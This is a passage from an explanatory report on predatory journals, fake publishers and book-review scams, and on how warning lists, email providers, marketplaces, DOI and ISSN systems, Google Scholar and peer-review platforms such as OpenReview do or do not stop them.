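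Which row applies to a user depends on where the journals come from. Only about 2,000 of the 15,191 journals that the Colorado team scanned were in DOAJ, so questionable ones were probably more common there than among the journals a typical biologist considers. Questionable journals are rarer still in reference lists, where Florath's software flagged as predatory only 0.051% of the references it could classify, or about one in 2,000. Journals that send unsolicited invitations are probably predatory much more often, so a warning about one of them deserves more weight.

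Rarity also makes it hard to find out what a tool has missed. Florath calculates that a person would have to check about 5,880 references that the software had passed, and find nothing wrong, to show that at most 0.051% of passed references were faulty.

None of this excuses the 88% result. Presumably none of the 50 *Financial Times* journals was predatory, so every flag was wrong, but a tool that wrongly flagged 5% of honest journals would have flagged two or three of them, not 44.

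### When a publisher can change its name in a day

Acuña describes warning people about such journals as "whack-a-mole". He told the University of Colorado Boulder that the company behind an exposed journal usually builds another website under another name. Entries on a list also go out of date. Richtig and colleagues found that by April 2019, about two years after Beall closed his site, 390 of his 1,161 publisher links (34%) did not lead to a usable publisher's website and another 16 produced a virus warning. Some of those publishers had probably closed, and others may have been trading under names Beall never listed.

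Generative AI makes replacement websites cheaper to build, but operators were already changing names quickly without it. Writer Beware found that one ghostwriting scam, USA Pen Press, had 29 websites. If the compiler of a warning list needs a week to collect complaints about each site, an operator who opens two a week will always be ahead.

A predatory journal can't evade an approved list by changing its name, because the new name won't be on the list. DOAJ generally won't consider an application from a new journal until it has been publishing for more than a year or has published at least ten research articles. This requirement also keeps honest new journals off the list. A criminal can avoid the wait by cloning a journal that DOAJ has already approved.

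Some evidence can still identify an operation after it changes its name. Acuña's software can look for reused website code, and Strauss recognised the director of the false guild from an earlier scheme. Šamárek and Martinek propose mapping the connections between authors, papers, journals and publishers, so that a group of journals with the same authors citing one another would stand out even if each looked normal alone. They do not report how many journals this would catch or wrongly accuse. They add that existing software learns mostly from the existing lists and so inherits their mistakes.

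The age of a web domain may be the most useful clue for authors, since a company that changes its name every few months always has a new domain. Strauss found in 2024 that Acquisition Database, which claimed to have connected writers with film producers since 2000, had registered its domain 62 days earlier. The warning sign is the contradiction between the two dates, because an honest new business also has a new domain but no reason to claim a long history. This check would not have exposed PageTurner, which kept its name for seven years.

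### Whether lists change where people publish

Richtig and colleagues counted the articles published each year by journals on Beall's list. These journals' total output grew every year from 2011 to 2017, as did that of the journals in DOAJ. This suggests that the list did not frighten many authors away while it was online. The listed journals' output fell in 2018, a year after Beall closed the site, when news organisations in several countries reported on predatory publishers.

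OMICS's output grew until 2015, levelled off in 2016 and fell from 2017, after the FTC had sued it. *Oncotarget*, a journal also on Beall's list, lost submissions after the citation database Web of Science suspended it. Frontiers stayed on the list and kept growing, which suggests that many authors either didn't know of Beall's judgement or disagreed with it.

Richtig and colleagues conclude that people have probably overestimated the list's influence. The evidence supports this but doesn't show that the list had no effect, because the journals might have grown even faster without it. The study used the final version of the list for all the years, so it couldn't compare a journal's output before and after Beall added it. It also left out the many listed journals that don't register DOIs. The timing of the later declines fits the lawsuit, the news reports and the Web of Science decision, but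 several of these events came close together, so the study can't separate their effects.

Many authors would ignore a warning even if they saw it. Jennifer Byrne, who studies research integrity at the University of Sydney, told Lius that it was "a bit patronizing" to treat authors in questionable journals as victims, since research suggests that many know what they are doing. Some can't afford the fees at better-known journals. A warning list can help someone who is about to be deceived, but it gives authors who already know about the journal no reason to stop unless an employer or funder refuses to count the paper. The Algerian list probably has more influence on these authors than Beall's did, because the government also uses it to define which journals the country recognises.

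Nobody appears to have done a similar study of authors who pay publishers and promoters. Writer Beware's warnings save some people money, but others look only after they have committed. A writer commenting on Strauss's article about the false guild said they had just submitted a manuscript to Austin Macauley and asked whether the company was reputable. Strauss said it wasn't and linked to her 2019 warning about it.

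## What email, marketplace and research platforms do

Companies can shut out a fraud that depends on their services, whereas a warning list can only be used to alert people to it. Supper Books, the fake reader group that Jason Sanford investigated, was selling reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. It used a Gmail account, a Discord server, a freelancer's Upwork profile, an American bank account and almost certainly a chatbot. All the companies involved forbid fraud, but each saw only its own part of the scheme, and most of the parts looked innocent.

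### The chatbot and the Gmail account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their chatbots for scams or deceptive impersonation, and they can refuse requests or close accounts. But a scammer who pastes in a novel's Amazon description and asks for a warm email to the author is making the same request as an honest publicist. The fraud happens when the scammer bills the author, and the chatbot may never see the invoice. The chatbot that advised "Alex" to wait before sending a payment link had more evidence, and its operator might have caught him. If a chatbot refuses, the scammer can switch to an open model on a private computer.

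Gmail applies its strictest rules to bulk senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must prove which domain the mail comes from, put a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing emails, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. In November 2025 Google began enforcing these requirements more strictly, in some cases by rejecting mail that doesn't comply.

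Supper Books did not need to send that many emails. A personal Gmail account can send up to 500 emails a day, according to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*. At that rate, a scammer could write to 10,000 authors in 20 days from one account, or in one day from 20 accounts.

Domain authentication doesn't help much either, because it shows only that a message came from the domain in its address. The email from someone posing as Elena Ferrante would pass because Gmail did send it. A misspelled copy of a publisher's domain can also pass if its owner sets it up correctly. Writer Beware has collected Gmail addresses that begin with "amazonstudios" and "penamerica.event", so Gmail evidently lets people open accounts under the names of well-known organisations.

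The rules are better suited to stopping predatory journals, which send form letters in bulk from their own domains. But Google counts only messages to personal accounts, and researchers get many of their invitations at university addresses. The rules don't cover those addresses, even if the university uses Google's paid email service. The one-click unsubscribe link also removes the recipient from only one mailing list, so a publisher with 700 journals could keep 700 lists. That may be one reason the academics in the 2016 study had relief for only about a month after unsubscribing.

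Recipients can also report an email as spam. Google tells developers that such reports are a strong signal to treat the sender's future mail as spam, but a scammer can escape that record by opening a new account. The best available figure on account closures is old and concerns a different fraud. *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) examined 712 Gmail addresses that scammers had used to pose as cryptocurrency wallet support, and found that Gmail had blocked 80 of them, or 11%.

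### Why a spam filter misses a letter written for one person

Spam filters check whether a message resembles mail that people have already rejected. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes several types. Some apply fixed rules, such as searching for a known phrase, some compare each message with stored examples, and others calculate a probability from the words. If "claim your prize" appears 50 times as often in spam as in wanted mail, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 50. A sentence about how a novel handles grief is about as likely to appear in a real reader's email as in spam, so it barely changes the odds.

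When the same text reaches 100,000 inboxes, a spam filter can use the first few complaints to protect the other recipients, but complaints help much less when a chatbot words each message differently. The first email from a fake book club usually has no link or attachment to scan, and it comes from Gmail's own servers, which a filter can't block without also blocking millions of honest people.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which the Gmail, Proofpoint and SpamAssassin filters became substantially less accurate when a language model reworded the phishing emails. AI can also write phishing emails that are much more personal than the ones people report. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took 6,000 emails from a large database of reported phishing and classed 3,937 as targeted. Language models rated only 8.6% of the targeted emails as personalised, against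 75% to 92% of emails that AI had written from people's public social media posts. The models may favour prose like their own, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A filter trained on the reported emails will therefore have seen few examples of convincing personal detail.

Google's filters are often credited with stopping 99.9% of spam. That figure covers all spam, most of which is easy to recognise. If one spam message in 1,000 were a tailored letter, a filter could miss all of them and still stop 99.9% of spam.

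The filters catch some of these emails, including most of the pitches sent to Rob Greene. But those pitches were very similar, and a sender who varied them more would probably get more through.

### Discord, Upwork and the bank

Discord's rules forbid scams and impersonation, but anyone can open a new server in minutes. One author who commented on Writer Beware found that a group called Litvibe had opened on 23 September 2025 and that all its fake members' profiles had been created the day before. Discord could search for that pattern. The author intended to report the group, mainly to make the scammers waste time starting again. Fake reader groups have since become rare, but nothing suggests that Discord caused the decline.

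Once a client pays a freelancer on Upwork, the two must communicate only through the platform, which gives the company a record of what they agreed. This could have saved customers money, but according to Writer Beware, the author who saw no advertising campaign had kept emailing the "publicist" and learned of the rule only when asking for a refund. Upwork also can't enforce a refund after the freelancer has withdrawn the money, so a scammer has good reason to withdraw it at once and keep the author happy for a few weeks.

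A bank transfer, which "Speier" readily accepted, gives the author even less protection. Banks can close the accounts that receive such payments, but they don't tell people like Strauss what came of their reports, so outsiders can't know how often accounts are closed.

### Paid reviews on Amazon and Goodreads

Amazon forbids paid reviews, and its *About Promotional Content* also bars brands from reviewing their own products. Goodreads, Amazon's site for readers, prohibits buying reviews and creating fake accounts to change a book's rating. Goodreads' *Q3 and Q4 2025 Terms of Service Report to California’s Attorney General* describes how it enforces these rules. When users flag a suspect review, staff typically look at it within 72 hours and can remove it or suspend the reviewer. If a book attracts unusual ratings, Goodreads may temporarily limit new ones. The report contains no figures on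 how many reviews Goodreads removed.

Amazon's software checks each review before it appears, using data that goes back to 1995. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024 and "hundreds of millions" in 2025. It took legal action against 115 sellers of fake reviews in two years, and more than 40 sellers and related websites stopped as a result of its cases in 2024. Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers* describes a July 2025 suit against a site that sold five-star reviews of Amazon products and of businesses listed by the bureau. PageTurner had displayed the bureau's accreditation. Amazon's figures cover everything it sells, with no separate count for books, and they leave out the fake reviews it missed.

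Amazon's filter can act only on reviews that somebody tries to post, so it can't stop a tipped-reader scammer who takes the money and posts nothing. The Readers Hub, a website, openly advertised paying each reader $20 to $25 for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. An author who placed an order there would have broken Amazon's and Goodreads' rules, and perhaps the FTC's rule on fake reviews, and so might hesitate to complain if no reviews appeared.

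More recently, some senders have posted free reviews as bait. One gave a book by Strauss a five-star review, then sent her free AI-written marketing materials, and asked for money a few emails later. No author had paid for the review, so Goodreads' ban on purchased reviews didn't obviously apply, though reviewing a book without reading it breaks another Goodreads rule. Few authors will report a five-star review. One who commented on Writer Beware's article had deleted the sender's emails and called it "a win" that the review was still up.

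### Firms that pose as Amazon

Some fake publishers use Amazon's name and charge authors for services related to Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), which is free. Amazon (2023) sued at least ten people and eight companies in October 2023, alleging that they used logos nearly identical to its own and sold authors worthless or substandard services. It had already taken over most of their web addresses through the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which lets a trademark owner claim an address someone registered in bad faith, but the defendants kept registering new ones.

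In February 2025 the court awarded Amazon $36.4 million in a default judgment, meaning nobody contested its evidence. Amazon (2025) did not report collecting any of the money but said it would consider how best to use whatever it recovered to benefit the people affected. The company also gave investigators information for the PageTurner prosecution.

The suit took 16 months and named only one group. When Amazon filed it, Writer Beware was already hearing about other emails, from an address that began "amazon.submissions", offering authors a fake KDP scheme. Amazon could act because it has a famous trademark, lawyers and investigators, which authors whose names are used by fake book clubs and professors whose names appear on fake papers usually lack.

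### A fake journal's address and serial number

The operator of a fake journal buys its web address from a company called a registrar. A trademark owner can challenge the address through the procedure that Amazon used, but a title like the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation* doesn't imitate any particular trademark. When Alan Said complained to that journal's registrar, the only result was a different author's name on the same paper. Registrars can suspend an address, but they are poorly equipped to decide who wrote a paper.

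The next step is an ISSN, an eight-digit number that identifies a journal or other serial. The website of the *Journal of Functional Materials*, one of the two titles that Brzozowski and Chung searched for on Zenodo, used an ISSN copied from a genuine Chinese journal. The last digit is calculated from the other seven to catch typing errors, so a copied number always passes the check. To notice the copying, a researcher has to look the number up in the ISSN register and compare the title and publisher with those on the website.

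### What a DOI certifies

The DOIs on the same website do not work, but Zenodo's do, and Maiberg notes that a Zenodo account is free. Zenodo sends each upload's title, authors and other details to DataCite, an agency that registers DOIs, and the link works immediately.

A working DOI therefore shows that somebody registered a record and gave the address where readers can find it. Nobody has to confirm that the named authors wrote the paper, that experts reviewed it or that the journal exists. Zenodo was built for sharing data, software and drafts, much of which never goes through a journal, so checking journals at upload would not suit most of its users.

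Uploaders can't alter the timestamp that DataCite's server adds to the registration record, and this timestamp exposed the backdated papers. Zenodo could automatically flag any new record that has an old publication date, names a journal and doesn't link to an earlier published version.

Other signs of standing are just as easy to overestimate:

| Sign | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
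| ISSN | A serial with this number exists | That the website belongs to it |
| DOI | Somebody registered this record | Who wrote the paper, or whether anyone reviewed it |
| Google Scholar listing | Google's software found something that looked like a paper | That the journal or the authors are genuine |
| ORCID number | Somebody opened an account | That the person used their own name |
| University email address | Somebody controls the address | That the name in it is theirs |

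### How a false paper reaches a scholar's profile

Google Scholar finds papers with software that crawls the web. A journal puts a PDF online with hidden labels that give the title, authors and date, and the crawler copies them. The software then looks for profiles that match the author's name and field. It adds the paper to the profiles of scholars who have chosen automatic updates and emails a suggestion to the others. A fake journal can put any name in the labels, and nobody has to ask the named scholar whether they wrote the paper.

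Brzozowski and Chung found that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index papers by invented authors without verifying them. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) created a scholar named Rachel So, openly identified as an AI, and published more than ten AI-generated papers under that name between March and October 2025. Other papers cited the work, and Rachel So received an invitation to peer-review.

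A scholar can delete a false paper from their own profile in seconds, but it will still appear in Google Scholar's search results until the website that hosts it takes it down. The owner of that website may be the person who fabricated the paper. Dominy reports that the false paper attributed to Eric Topol vanished within hours of Topol's public warning. The one attributed to Diomidis Spinellis had been online for about nine months before he heard of it. All 1,655 papers on Zenodo still had active DOIs in May 2026, at least a month after most of them went up. Nobody appears to have measured how long removal usually takes.

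### Proposals to verify researchers

Most proposals for verifying researchers' identities start with ORCID, a free service that gives each researcher a permanent number. It helps distinguish two people called Wei Zhang, but it doesn't check who is opening an account or stop one person from opening several. The publishers' trade association STM wants journals to use "trust markers", which are details in an ORCID record that someone else has confirmed, such as a job confirmed by the university. STM's guidance reserves passport checks for cases where all other methods fail, according to Retraction Watch.

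Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications is building a separate registry, opensci.id, which would link verified researchers to their employers and publications. A journal could compare a manuscript's authors with the registry and look more closely at any who didn't match. Dominy describes the project favourably, and his article discloses that JMIR Publications owns the journal he writes for.

Either system could have helped Mohamed Shaaban, whose impersonator had to get past a genuine Elsevier journal. But they would not have stopped the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*, which almost certainly added the names itself and so had no reason to check them. To keep such papers off scholars' profiles, Google Scholar would have to consult the registry, or at least ask scholars before adding papers.

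### Ninety-four reviewers who were somebody else

Publishers have commonly relied on university email addresses to confirm identity. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how this failed at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles peer review for most of the leading AI conferences. In 2024 and 2025, OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Each had an email address that the user had confirmed by clicking a link. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities and two to universities that had closed.

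The impostors wanted to review their own papers. They signed up with another researcher's name, employer and publications, but with an email address they controlled. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, called aliases, so someone with an ordinary account could make one that looked like a professor's. The impostors then asked to review papers on the same subject as their own, or adjusted the false profile until the software that assigns reviewers matched them. Some created several profiles to improve their chances, and some traded good reviews with friends.

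Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview blocked all 94 false profiles before they did real damage. Andrew McCallum, who created the platform, called 94 a relatively small number among thousands of reviewers, and Shah guesses that about one profile in 200 is false. The investigation covered only AI conferences, and nobody knows how common false profiles are elsewhere.

A verified email address can also belong to a researcher whose work looks invented. Brzozowski and Chung describe a profile under the name Mei-Lin Zhang on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. Its email address, at a Nigerian university, had passed verification. The profile listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to radiography, none of which had been cited. At least three listed Elena Vasquez as a co-author, and one also listed Aris Thorne, a name that Google's Gemini often generates for invented people.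 Brzozowski and Chung don't establish who controls the profile.

Shah and colleagues recommend checking reviewers against something harder to fake, such as the email address or ORCID login they used for earlier papers. Reviewers with no earlier papers would need an established researcher to vouch for them. Platforms could check profiles created just before a deadline more closely, and universities could question any alias that resembles another person's name. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Identity theft* suggests that the scheme needs some complicity inside the university, which is one reason universities may have to act too.

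Each of these checks burdens some honest people. Independent scholars, retired scientists and many doctors have no university address, and there is no agreed list of which institutions to trust. A newcomer at a little-known university may not know anyone who could vouch for them. Platforms that track reviewers' computers or ask for passports must protect the private data they collect. If one reviewer in 200 were an impostor and a passport check put off 2% of the honest ones, then among 10,000 reviewers the check would stop at most 50 impostors and lose 199 honest people.

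Richard Northover, who worked on STM's guidance, told Retraction Watch that publishers should judge the risk case by case and not ask everyone for "their retina scan and fingerprints". A retired scientist replied in the comments that he still reviewed papers but no longer had a university address. He thought adding hurdles was hardly practical when journals already struggle to find reviewers.
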